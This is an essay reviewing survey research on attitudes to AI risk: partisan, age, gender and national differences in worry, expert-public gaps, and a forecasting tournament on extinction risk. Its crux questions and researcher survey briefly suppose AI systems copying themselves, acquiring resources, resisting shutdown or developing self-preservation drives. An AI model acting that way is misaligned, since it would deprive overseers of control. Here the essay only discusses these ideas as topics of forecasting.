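In *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (2023), O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues applied similar ideas to AI. In spring 2021, they surveyed 3,524 American adults and 425 students on an online master's course in computing, most of whom already worked in technology. They measured individualism and egalitarianism, much as Kahan does. They also measured risk aversion, the habit of avoiding small risks even when that means giving up larger benefits, and techno-scepticism, which here means a general distrust of new technology rather than doubt about AI catastrophe.

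They analysed the public's answers with a *structural equation model*, which is a set of linked equations. Researchers specify which things influence which others, then estimate how strong each link must be to reproduce the correlations in the data. In this model, a person's values and circumstances affect how much benefit they expect from AI, and all of these affect whether they want people to use it and governments to regulate it.

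The table shows how much of the variation in five opinions the model explained. Explaining 27 percent means that using a person's values and circumstances to guess their opinion would cut the squared error by 27 percent, compared with guessing the average for everybody.

| Opinion | Explained without the four values | Explained with them | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will benefit me | 13.4% | 27.4% | 72.6% |
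| AI will benefit society | 11.0% | 26.2% | 73.8% |
| People should use AI | 46.1% | 47.0% | 53.0% |
| Someone should manage AI carefully | 9.0% | 23.5% | 76.5% |
| The government should regulate AI | 8.4% | 20.1% | 79.9% |

Adding values at least doubled how much the model could explain for four of the five opinions, so values clearly matter. The exception is support for using AI, which the model already predicts from whether people expect to benefit, nearly the same opinion. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues advise caution about the 47 percent because the model fitted answers about support less well.

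Even so, worldview usually leaves about three quarters of the variation in people's opinions about AI unexplained. Some of that is noise from people who click through online surveys without reading them. The rest could come from what people know about AI, their experience of it, or values that nobody measured. Explaining a quarter of the variation still makes worldview an important influence, but it doesn't determine what people think.

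Some of the associations also run opposite to what a theory about fear of technology would predict. Individualists tended to support AI and techno-sceptics to oppose it, as expected. But egalitarians, who are usually wary of new technologies, supported AI more than other people did. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that egalitarians may have hoped automated systems would weaken unfair hierarchies. Egalitarian members of the public were also more favourable to AI weapons. Risk-averse people were somewhat more favourable to AI overall. This may be because the risk aversion that remains after a model accounts for distrust of technology includes a liking for things that promise safety, such as earlier diagnosis of disease.

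Techno-scepticism is the least surprising predictor and probably the least informative. Two of the four statements that measured it were "I am worried about where all this technology is leading" and "technology has become dangerous and unmanageable". People who agree with these are already worried about technology in general, so we would expect them to be cool towards AI too.

The researchers asked about values before they mentioned AI, so that thinking about AI couldn't affect those answers. But they assumed that values drive opinions of AI, and as they acknowledge, a model with different causal paths could fit the same data. They also measured support for AI rather than fear of it, and did so over a year before ChatGPT came out.

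### Two parties change places

American party politics is a tougher test because pollsters have asked about it for years. WIOD's *Poll* (2023) reported an August 2023 YouGov survey in which 75 percent of Democrats and 78 percent of Republicans thought AI could one day threaten the existence of the human race. In October 2026, a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation, found that about three quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times.

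These results can't show polarisation by themselves. One question is about whether AI could be dangerous and the other is about how fast it should be developed, and a person can think AI is dangerous but also that China must not develop it first. To show that the parties moved apart, a pollster has to ask members of both the same question more than once.

Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to say so in both 2021 and 2023, according to Tech Brew (2025). *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that the gap had closed by June 2025. Concern among Democrats rose from 31 percent in 2021 to 46 percent in 2023 and 51 percent in June 2025, while concern among Republicans fell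 nine points after 2023, to 50 percent. A year later, Pew announced that Democrats had become the more worried party.

Answers to YouGov's repeated question about AI ending humanity show a similar pattern by ideology, with liberals about as concerned as conservatives in 2023 and much more concerned by 2026. So there is good evidence that Americans have polarised over AI, and that the two sides have swapped places on at least one question.

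This fits poorly with the idea that fear of AI comes from a fixed worldview. People's views on equality and authority don't usually change much in five years, so if conservatism itself made people fear AI in 2021, it should have done so in 2026. Cultural cognition explains the change better, because under that theory a group can decide later what a new technology means to it. Kahan's theory would also roughly predict the eventual direction, with the left more worried. But his experiment suggests that information alone should widen the gap. Between 2021 and 2023, Americans learned a great deal about AI, mostly through ChatGPT, yet concern rose by a similar amount in both parties, and they diverged only afterwards.

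A change of president may explain the divergence better. *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2024, 70 percent of Republicans and 54 percent of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. In March 2025, two months after Donald Trump returned to office, Pew asked a somewhat different question, and only 38 percent of Republicans said they distrusted the United States to regulate AI, compared with 56 percent of Democrats. The change in wording may account for part of the Republican drop, but it is unlikely to explain why the parties switched places. American AI companies had not become easier to regulate in the meantime, but Republicans had more faith in the people now in charge.

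The Washington Times (2026) reported that, in the Axios Harris poll of corporate reputations, Republicans and Democrats viewed AI companies about equally in 2024, but by 2026 Democrats had almost no favourable view of them. The newspaper linked the change to an administration that promotes AI and has reversed earlier federal oversight. But in the same poll, 35 percent of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive in the past year, compared with 44 percent of Republicans.

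If voters took their cue from the president, their worry about AI, or at least their lack of worry, came partly from him. Worry could also be reasonable, since a Democrat who thinks the government won't restrain AI companies has grounds for greater concern if they are right about the government. The parties still agree on a good deal. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults, including most people in both parties, said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their own side was better equipped to handle AI, which suggests that neither party has yet given its voters a clear position to adopt.

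### The young catch up

Age used to be a fairly simple predictor of worry about AI, with older people more worried. Answers to Pew's question about AI in daily life show how that changed. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives the share of each age group that was more concerned than excited.

| Age | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 42% | 47% | 55% |
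| 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 59% | 52% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 61% | 56% | 59% |

In 2023, people aged 65 and over were 19 percentage points more likely to be concerned about AI than people under 30, but by June 2026 the gap was four points. Part of the narrowing comes from new people entering the youngest group, since everyone aged 18 to 22 in 2026 was too young to take part in 2021. But it seems unlikely that a prior belief about minds or authority spread so quickly among young people alone.

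Worry about jobs is a more likely reason. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of adults under 30 who expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs rose from 61 to 73 percent, and their general concern rose by 16 points. Among people aged 65 and over, many of whom have retired, general concern rose by only five points. A 22-year-old looking for a first job has more to lose from automation than a pensioner. This worry is about something AI might do, whether or not the jobs disappear.

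Other polls show how much the age pattern depends on the question. In December 2025, Balara (2025) reported a Fox News poll in which voters under 30 were more likely than those aged 65 and over to want AI developed slowly and carefully. In the next month's Fox News poll, the older voters were more likely to say that AI use was moving too fast. The December question offered rapid development as a way to stay ahead of countries like China, which may have appealed to older voters who would otherwise have preferred a slower pace. In AP-NORC's October 2026 poll, younger adults were again more worried.

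Gender has been a steadier predictor. In Pew's 2024 survey of the American public, 55 percent of women and 46 percent of men were more concerned than excited about AI. Women were also more likely than men to want a slower pace in both Fox News polls. Job losses don't seem to explain the gap, because women and men were about equally worried about them. Women were more worried about losing human connection, by 63 to 52 percent. They also had less reason to accept AI's risks, because fewer of them expected to gain from it. Only 18 percent of women thought AI was more likely to benefit than harm them personally, compared with 31 percent of men.

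McClain and colleagues also surveyed AI experts and found an even wider gender gap in excitement than among the public. Among experts, 53 percent of men and 30 percent of women were more excited than concerned, compared with 15 and 7 percent among the public. The public's gap could not have matched the experts' 23 points because so few people were excited, but the result still shows that expertise doesn't bring men and women to the same view.

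### Faith, temperament and country

Shyam Sankar's remark that religious people are the most sceptical of AI implied that secular people should be more susceptible to visions of doom. American politics provides a rough check, because Republicans are on average more religious than Democrats. Republicans were the more worried party in 2021 but the less worried one in 2026. Religiosity didn't change enough in those five years to explain the reversal, so it can't be the main cause of the party gap. It could still matter for individuals within each party. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues left religion out of their model. In Dreksler's survey, religious members of the public favoured a ban on conscious AI while religious researchers favoured developing it, which gives no reason to expect religion to have a single effect.

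Experiments haven't settled it either. In 2023, Mustafa Karataş and Keisha Cutright reported in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that prompting people to think about God made them more willing to accept recommendations from AI. They suggested that such thoughts remind people of human limits. Don Moore and colleagues reported in the same journal in 2024 that they couldn't replicate the result. In any case, people who accept recommendations from AI may still worry that it could cause human extinction.

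Personality has a clearer but less interesting connection with fear. A 2022 study by Cornelia Sindermann and colleagues, summarised in *Misalignments in AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), linked fear of AI to neuroticism in both Chinese and German participants. Neuroticism is a tendency to feel anxious, sad or irritable, so people who score highly on it worry more about most things. Jan-Philipp Stein and colleagues found in 2024 that agreeable people had more positive attitudes to AI and people prone to conspiracy beliefs had more negative ones. Conspiracy beliefs are closer to a worldview than a personality trait, since they involve a general expectation that powerful groups are hiding something. That suspicion isn't wholly unreasonable here, because AI companies are powerful and do keep secrets.

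Worry about AI varies widely between countries. *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports a Pew survey of 25 countries. In the median country, 34 percent of adults were more concerned than excited, 16 percent were more excited than concerned, and 42 percent felt both equally. In the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece, about half were more concerned than excited. Across the countries surveyed, older people, women, people with less education and people who used the internet less often were particularly likely to be worried.

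People in richer countries aren't always more worried about AI than people in poorer ones. A 2021 survey by Patrick Gage Kelley and colleagues of more than 10,000 people in eight countries, including Brazil, found mostly worry in developed countries and excitement in developing ones. But in Pew's 2025 survey, Brazil was among the most worried countries, alongside much richer ones. The two surveys asked different questions, so Brazilians may not have changed their minds.

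### Do people who use AI worry less?

In 2026, AI appeared for the first time in the top ten of Chapman University's survey of Americans' fears. Fear that AI would harm the political process came third, and fear that it would hurt the economy came seventh. Corrupt government officials came first, as they do every year. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* adds that people who used AI a lot worried about it less. The Decoder reported that in Anthropic's own survey, people who used AI daily at work were also much less worried about losing their jobs.

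The simplest interpretation is that using AI calms people, as the othering explanation would predict. Someone who has watched a chatbot miscount the chairs in a photograph may find it hard to imagine the same program taking over the world. But calm people may also be quicker to start using AI, or something else could make people both calm and keen to use it. David Brancaccio, who reported on the Chapman survey for Marketplace, said he couldn't tell from the data whether familiarity bred trust or enthusiasts were optimists by nature.

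Kahan's nanotechnology study shows how misleading such a correlation can be. Among participants who hadn't read the extra paragraphs, 81 percent of those who already knew something about nanotechnology thought its benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 47 percent of the rest. Giving information to people who knew little didn't make their average opinion more favourable, although many researchers had concluded from similar polls that learning about the technology made people like it. The people who already knew about it were also less worried about mad cow disease, private gun ownership and nuclear power, which reading about nanotechnology can't have caused.

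A more likely explanation is that certain kinds of people learn about nanotechnology early. Education, individualism, being white and being male all predicted familiarity. Kahan's team estimated that a white man with a doctorate and strongly individualistic values had a 63 percent chance of being familiar with nanotechnology. Individualists tend to play down technological risks, so their values could have made them both interested in nanotechnology and relaxed about it. Heavy users of AI may differ from other people in a similar way. For example, people who use AI every day at work probably have jobs in which it helps them more than it threatens them.

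Trends over time are hard to reconcile with the idea that using AI strongly reduces worry about it. Far more Americans used AI in 2026 than in 2023, yet Pew's measure of concern was 52 percent in both years. Most adults under 30 say they use chatbots, and they are the group whose concern kept rising. They were as likely to say that chatbots hurt their own creativity as that chatbots helped it. People can also learn what they dislike about a product by using it every day.

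Knowing about AI may have a different effect from using it, since someone can use a chatbot every day without reading anything about AI safety. In the late 2024 YouGov survey reported by MarketingProfs, people who said they knew a great deal about AI were more concerned about extinction than the public as a whole. Brauner and colleagues cite a study by Lee and colleagues in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw greater risks in AI. But we can't tell from a survey whether reading about AI frightened these people or fear made them read about it.

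Researchers could test directly whether using AI changes people's fears by giving AI tools to a random half of a group of non-users, then measuring everyone's fears some months later. The study would have to ask about several dangers separately, because using the tools might ease people's worries about their jobs without easing their fear of human extinction.

### What experts see differently

AI experts, the people most familiar with the technology, are much less worried about it than the public. In Pew's 2024 surveys, 15 percent of experts and 51 percent of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Twenty-five percent of experts were very worried about job losses, compared with 56 percent of the public. Seventy-six percent of experts thought AI was more likely to benefit than harm them personally, compared with 24 percent of the public. But 70 percent of experts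 were highly worried that people would get inaccurate information from AI, slightly more than among the public, and 55 percent of each group were highly worried about bias.

Brauner and colleagues compared how the German public and academic AI experts weigh AI's risks against its benefits. They asked 1,100 members of the public and 119 experts, most of them also in Germany, about 71 possible developments over the next ten years, ranging from AI creating many jobs to AI considering humans a threat. Each participant rated 15 of these developments for likelihood, risk, usefulness and overall value.

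The researchers then estimated how strongly people's ratings of risk and benefit predicted their overall judgement of AI. Risk counted about half as much as benefit for the public (coefficients of −0.361 and 0.703) and about a third as much for experts (−0.195 and 0.623). If someone's risk rating rose by ten points, their overall judgement should fall by about 3.6 points for a member of the public and 2 points for an expert. To offset this, their benefit rating would have to rise by about five points for a member of the public and three for an expert.

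So experts and the public would sometimes disagree about a development even if they agreed on how risky and useful it was. In practice, experts saw less risk on average and more benefit than the public did, and they thought AI was much less likely to destroy humanity or escape human control.

The coefficients show how ratings go together but not how people reached them. Someone who simply dislikes AI may call it risky, useless and bad without weighing its risks and benefits. This seems to have been more common among the public. Their ratings of risk and benefit had a correlation of −0.64, so people who saw AI as riskier tended to see it as less useful. Among experts the correlation was only −0.30, which suggests that they were better able to see AI as both risky and useful.

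The experts differed from the public before they learned anything about AI, so their knowledge may not explain why they are calmer. About 78 percent of Brauner's experts were men, compared with just under half of the public sample, and their median age was 36.5, compared with 51. O'Shaughnessy's computing students were also mostly male, and they were younger, richer, less individualistic and less averse to risk than the public. They were also much less suspicious of technology, since people who distrust it rarely take a master's degree in computing. Most of these traits were associated with support for AI among people who had never studied it.

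Experts may also have a motive to think well of AI, because many of them make a living from it. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found mixed evidence for such motivated reasoning. The students they surveyed rated the social benefit of self-driving cars 1.29 points higher than the public did, on a five-point scale. But they rated systems that recommend news, videos and products slightly lower than the public did, although the technology industry makes a lot of money from them. If self-interest were the main influence, the students should have rated those systems higher too.

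Among the experts Pew surveyed, 60 percent of those at colleges and universities had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 percent of those at private companies. The company experts may have been loyal to their employers, or they may have seen safety work that outsiders couldn't. The two groups had much the same views on whether the government could regulate AI effectively.

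## Why do researchers and forecasters still disagree after hearing each other's arguments?

AI experts are calmer than the public on average, but they disagree with each other and with professional forecasters, sometimes by a factor of more than a hundred. One possible reason is that the two sides have never properly listened to each other. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this by getting them to talk in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The tournament brought together 169 people, according to the Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025). Some were specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war or pandemics, and others were superforecasters, who have a measured record of unusually accurate predictions. The Institute rewarded both persuasive arguments and accurate forecasts.

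AI experts and superforecasters did not persuade each other much. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. Experts also gave higher figures for other causes of extinction, including nuclear war and disease, but the gap was much wider for AI. A gloomier outlook among experts could therefore explain only part of the difference.

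Some readers thought the tournament hadn't been a fair test. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before, and that a few months spent discussing them alongside a dozen other topics wasn't enough to absorb them. Peter McCluskey, who took part, admitted he had forgotten that some clever people thought recent progress in AI was mostly hype, so he was unprepared to argue with them.

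### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Institute ran a smaller, more intensive follow-up as an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents agree to describe each other's views fairly and work out together what evidence would change their minds. Eleven participants were sceptics who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 percent in the tournament. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The other 11 were concerned about AI, and the organisers expected them to put the chance above 10 percent. This group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, found mainly through the effective altruism movement and staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project.

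The sceptics prepared by reading a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, who thinks this may be the most important century in history. Participants then argued on an online forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two had to summarise each other's positions. Most of the sceptics also questioned specialists from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

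They were forecasting whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined this as human extinction, or a collapse that kept the world's population below one million, or its yearly economic output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. This is much narrower than Bostrom's definition because it excludes a miserable or stagnant future with billions of people.

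The concerned participants' median estimate fell from 25 to 20 percent. Six of them lowered their estimates and none raised them. The sceptics moved in both directions. Their median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, but their mean fell from 0.54 to 0.46 percent.

Even this small convergence didn't come entirely from the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to government and public responses to AI after the release of GPT-4. One of them went from 60 to 30 percent, partly because many leading figures had signed a public statement about the danger. The statement might frighten other readers, but this participant took it as a sign that people would act. The project had no comparison group that made the same forecasts without debating, so we can't tell how much the participants would have changed their estimates anyway.

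In a survey at the end of the project, both sides summarised the opposing arguments well. This is evidence against misunderstanding, one of four explanations Rosenberg and colleagues consider for why the two sides stayed so far apart. Sceptics could explain why an AI might seek power whatever its goal, and concerned participants could explain why killing every last human would be hard. One sceptic, whom the report calls Blake, wrote his summary in an opponent's voice and complained of his own team's "smug dismissiveness".

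That makes simple ignorance an unlikely explanation, though people can summarise an argument without appreciating its force. Some participants still thought the other group had misunderstood them or got the facts wrong, but seven of the 11 sceptics and six of the 11 concerned participants said they were satisfied with their opponents.

Researchers in other fields can be stubborn too. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had worked with their opponents whether either side had changed its beliefs. About 34 percent said yes, 24 percent said no, and 41 percent gave some version of "it's complicated".

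### Looking for questions that would change their minds

Another possibility is that the two sides expected different things to happen over the next few years. If so, they should come to agree as events prove one of them right. The project looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's mind about the larger question. Participants and organisers suggested about 250, most of them about whether something would happen by 2030. For the most promising ones, each participant estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers then calculated how likely the participant should think a catastrophe would be if the event didn't happen.

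A useful crux has to be reasonably likely as well as important. Almost anyone would be alarmed to learn that an AI had tried to poison a city, but someone who puts the chance of such an attempt at one in a million can't expect to learn much by waiting to see whether one happens.

Rosenberg and colleagues give an example for each side of how informative the best questions were. In the first, a concerned person puts the chance of catastrophe at 25 percent. An event with a 20 percent chance of happening would lower that estimate to 6.2 percent if it happened and raise it to 29.7 percent if it didn't. In the second, a sceptic starts at 1 percent, and an event that is also 20 percent likely would raise their estimate to 3.37 percent if it happened and lower it to 0.41 percent if it didn't. The best question was roughly this informative for at least half of each group. Its answer would give them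 between 5 and 10 percent of the information they would get from learning for certain whether the catastrophe would happen.

These examples don't have to concern the same event, but it is worth seeing what would follow if they did.

| | Concerned | Sceptic | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 25% | 1% | 24 |
| If the event happens (20% chance) | 6.2% | 3.37% | 2.83 |
| If it doesn't happen (80% chance) | 29.7% | 0.41% | 29.29 |

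There is a 20% chance that the event happens, which would leave the two people only 2.83 points apart. Otherwise they will be 29.29 points apart, further than before. The expected gap is 0.2 × 2.83 + 0.8 × 29.29, which is 24 points, the same as their original gap. So a question can inform both people without bringing them closer on average.

A consistent forecaster's present estimate must equal the average of their possible future estimates, weighted by how likely each one is. For the concerned person, 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25. If they expected their estimate to be lower on average after hearing the news, they should lower it now. So if two people agree on how likely an event is, they can't expect the outcome to shrink the gap between their estimates on average.

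People who disagree about the risk of extinction can expect to converge if they disagree about whether an earlier event will happen but agree on how it would change the risk. Rosenberg and colleagues imagine Alice, who gives extinction a 1 percent chance, and Bob, who gives it 40 percent. Both think extinction is 90 percent likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and less than 1 percent likely if it doesn't. Alice gives such growth a 1 percent chance, and Bob gives it 44 percent. Once they know whether the growth has happened, they will nearly agree about extinction.

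The project found no such question. One of the best for bringing the sides together was whether METR (then called ARC Evals), which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap by about 5 percent, from 22.7 to about 21.5 points.

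Here are six of the questions, with the median answers from each group.

| Event by 2030 | Chance: concerned / sceptics | Concerned: if it happens / if not | Sceptics: if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar body finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.10% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers say their estimate of the risk has halved | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
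| The median superforecaster gives extinction from AI at least a 5% chance | 30% / 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1% / 0.02% |
| AIs kill large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events | 5% / 0.25% | 17% / 23.4% | 1.3% / 0.10% |
| Countries enforce a pause in AI development of at least six months | 5% / 3% | 9% / 21.8% | 0.09% / 0.10% |
| The US government requires testing of AI before deployment | 80% / 10% | 21% / 21% | 0.10% / 0.10% |

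Each figure is a median and may come from a different person, so the numbers in a row don't always average out as one forecaster's should. They do show that the two sides were looking for different evidence. The concerned mostly cared whether researchers would work out how to make AI safe. The sceptics were looking for an AI that did something dangerous, or for technology that could kill everybody. Some popular topics, including faster American economic growth and whether AI became a partisan issue, didn't matter to the typical member of either group.

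Lethal incidents would apparently lead sceptics to raise their estimates thirteenfold and the concerned to lower theirs, perhaps because the concerned think deaths would frighten governments into acting. But in an earlier version of this question, the concerned said such incidents would raise their estimate to 37 percent. Participants were advised to spend only ten minutes on that version. Each group had 11 people and the answers were hurried, so we shouldn't rely heavily on any single row.

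People with low estimates should also expect those estimates to change little. Someone who gives a catastrophe a 0.1 percent chance can't consistently think there is more than a one in ten chance of ever raising that estimate to 1 percent, because a one in ten chance of a 1 percent estimate accounts for the whole 0.1 percent. The sceptics could therefore be open-minded and still expect their estimates to change very little by 2030.

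### Waiting for one's friends to move

Of the questions due to be settled by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics' question was about superforecasters, and the concerned group's was about five researchers who work on alignment, or making AI pursue the goals people intend: Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah. If at least three of these researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6 percent, but the median sceptic's wouldn't change.

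The Forecasting Research Institute distinguishes two reasons why someone might follow their peers. *Normative influence* means deferring to them simply because they are peers. *Informational influence* means assuming that sensible people who changed their minds must have learned something. Borrowing a belief for this second reason can be reasonable. If every weather forecaster in the country changed tomorrow's forecast from sun to rain, it would make sense to take an umbrella without asking what they had seen. The Institute thinks informational influence is the more likely explanation, though it didn't test this.

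The result is also a little circular for the sceptics, because nine of the 11 were superforecasters. They were being asked, in part, whether they would worry more if people like them, possibly including themselves, became more worried. Even so, if the concerned listen mainly to alignment researchers and the sceptics mainly to superforecasters, the same announcement can change one group's view without changing the other's. Relying on other people's views also risks an information cascade, in which people follow each other and disregard their own evidence.

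### Agreement over a thousand years

The third explanation is that the two sides expect different things in the longer run, though Rosenberg and colleagues found surprising agreement about how capable AI will become. The median sceptic gave a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95 percent of economically important fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88 percent.

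They also gave similar answers about a wider range of bad outcomes over the next thousand years. These included extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the human population because of AI with the wrong goals, and average human well-being falling below 4 out of 10. The median concerned participant gave a 40 percent chance that at least one of these would happen, and the median sceptic gave 30 percent.

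The groups differed much more about timing. The concerned group put most of the danger before 2100, while the sceptics spread it more evenly over the thousand years. A 30 percent risk spread evenly over ten centuries is about 3 percent per century. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450.

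Similar answers don't amount to agreement about existential risk, because someone who expects AI to make life miserable in 2700 and someone who expects it to kill everyone in 2040 could both have answered 35 percent. A reader of the Institute's summary also pointed out that AI might "displace" humans in different ways. People might hand decisions to AI advisers that really act in their interests, or gradually turn themselves into machines. So two people could give different dates without disagreeing about how powerful AI would become.

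The two groups still disagree when the question doesn't depend on whether a few people would survive. The median concerned participant gave a 32 percent chance that AI would kill more than 60 percent of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, while the median sceptic gave 1 percent. Those answers are closer than the ones they gave about existential catastrophe, but still far apart.

Some of the sceptics weren't reassured by their own low estimates. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another thought that governments should respond to a 1 percent chance of losing 60 percent of humanity in the same way as to a 25 percent chance. Someone who gives a low estimate may therefore support the same precautions as someone who is far more worried.

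### Slow worlds and extinct mammoths

The last explanation is that the disagreement goes beyond AI. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. On that view, human extinction within a single lifetime looks very unlikely, and anyone who predicts it needs strong evidence. The concerned started from the history of species. Many large mammals died out when humans spread across the continents, so something more intelligent than us looks dangerous to them by default.

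They also disagreed about how far to trust long theoretical arguments. The sceptics distrusted them because every extra step is another chance to be wrong. If an argument has five independent steps, each with an 80 percent chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is about 33 percent. The concerned were more willing to follow such arguments, and one of them replied that survival also depends on a long chain of things going right.

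These differences affect how people interpret new evidence. Suppose someone predicts that by 2030 an AI will resist being shut down. A person who thinks AI is dangerous may picture a machine fighting off a government, while a sceptic may picture a program that technically counts because it restarts itself after a crash. They could give the prediction the same probability while having different events in mind, which would make it hard for any single news story to settle the argument.

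Rosenberg and colleagues inferred these worldviews from what participants wrote and said. Unlike researchers on cultural cognition, they didn't measure people's general assumptions before the debate, so they can't show that the assumptions came first. Someone who has decided that AI is dangerous may then find the fate of the mammoths more relevant. Facts can also change worldviews. One concerned participant lowered their estimate after learning more about how often other species had died out when humans arrived.

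### Do sceptics simply not know the arguments?

The sceptics in the collaboration had spent weeks on the arguments, but most AI researchers haven't. Field thinks this helps to explain why many of them aren't worried. In his survey, 63 percent of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, and 58 percent were similarly unfamiliar with scalable oversight, which means keeping control of AI systems as they become more capable than humans. Among people who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15 percent thought we could always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

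Field concludes that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. The evidence for this is weak. He calls the link between familiarity and concern strong, but the correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and the view that catastrophic risks are overstated is only −0.23. Squaring this shows that familiarity accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in opinion.

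More importantly, people who are already worried about AI have a reason to read about AI safety, and they learn its vocabulary by reading. Catholics are probably more likely than other people to know the word "transubstantiation", but teaching everyone else the word wouldn't make them Catholic. People can also accept an idea without knowing its name. Most respondents were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, but 51 percent agreed that advanced AIs would develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to what the term means.

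Field's randomly assigned readings were a better test of cause and effect, but they were short and produced no significant change in opinion. The Institute's sceptics were exposed to far more of the arguments and still finished with a forecast of 0.12 percent. Their reaction shows that a person can know the arguments well and reject them, but the organisers had chosen them partly for their sceptical views, so ordinary machine-learning researchers might be easier to persuade.

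It is also unclear whom Field's 111 respondents represent. He emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, and around 10 percent responded. People interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond. Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge, which also funded the study.

Not all respondents fit neatly into Field's "controllable tool" or "uncontrollable agent" cluster. Before the readings, 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that these risks are overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, since someone can think that a danger deserves attention and that other people exaggerate it.

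Safety researchers in the survey also agreed more than any other group that some AIs, now or in the future, may be *moral patients*, beings whose welfare we should care about. They averaged 4.29 out of 5, compared with 3.29 for academics and 3.21 for people in industry. They were also the least likely to think catastrophic risks are overstated. But the safety researchers' figures come from only about ten people, and perhaps only seven, because every average Field gives for them is one that seven people's answers could produce.

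### An evening at Harvard

A different kind of audience changed its views much more easily. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes, spent 35 minutes discussing the subject with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher who raised objections, and then took questions. Soares and Kestin surveyed the audience before and after the event and published the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

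About 180 people attended, and 89 of them could be matched across both surveys. Both times, they estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power if companies could develop it largely unimpeded. The mean estimate among those 89 rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Most didn't change their answer, while 29 raised it and six lowered it.

| How much people had heard about the subject before | Number | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change in points |
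|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers' answers changed the most, and none of the self-described experts became more worried. This may be reasonable, because people learn more from an argument they haven't heard before. Familiarity with the arguments could also explain why the views of Field's specialists and the Institute's participants hardly changed. But only two of the ten experts changed their answers, so the downward shift in that group could easily be chance.

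The results also count against Field's explanation of scepticism. Before the talk, people who had heard a lot about AI risk gave no higher estimates than people who had heard little, and after it they gave lower ones on average. But attendance was voluntary, and a talk with that title probably attracted few people who thought the subject silly, so well-informed sceptics may be underrepresented.

The increase is hard to interpret because the study had no comparison group. Kestin and Soares compared their audience with earlier polls of AI researchers, voters and Harvard students, but those polls can't show what the same 89 people would have said after a different event. Twenty-nine answers rose and six fell, which is too lopsided to be random, so something about the event probably mattered. The arguments may have persuaded people, but people may also have enjoyed agreeing with an engaging speaker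 or felt that the organisers hoped for higher numbers, though the survey was anonymous.

The experiment had only one speaker, Soares, who was also one of the two people studying his effect. Researchers could find out more by randomly assigning volunteers to hear Soares, an equally good speaker who rejected his conclusion, or a talk about something else. If both AI talks moved people by the same amount in opposite directions, the result would be better evidence of the power of a good talk than of the strength of either case. A second survey some months later would show whether the change lasted.

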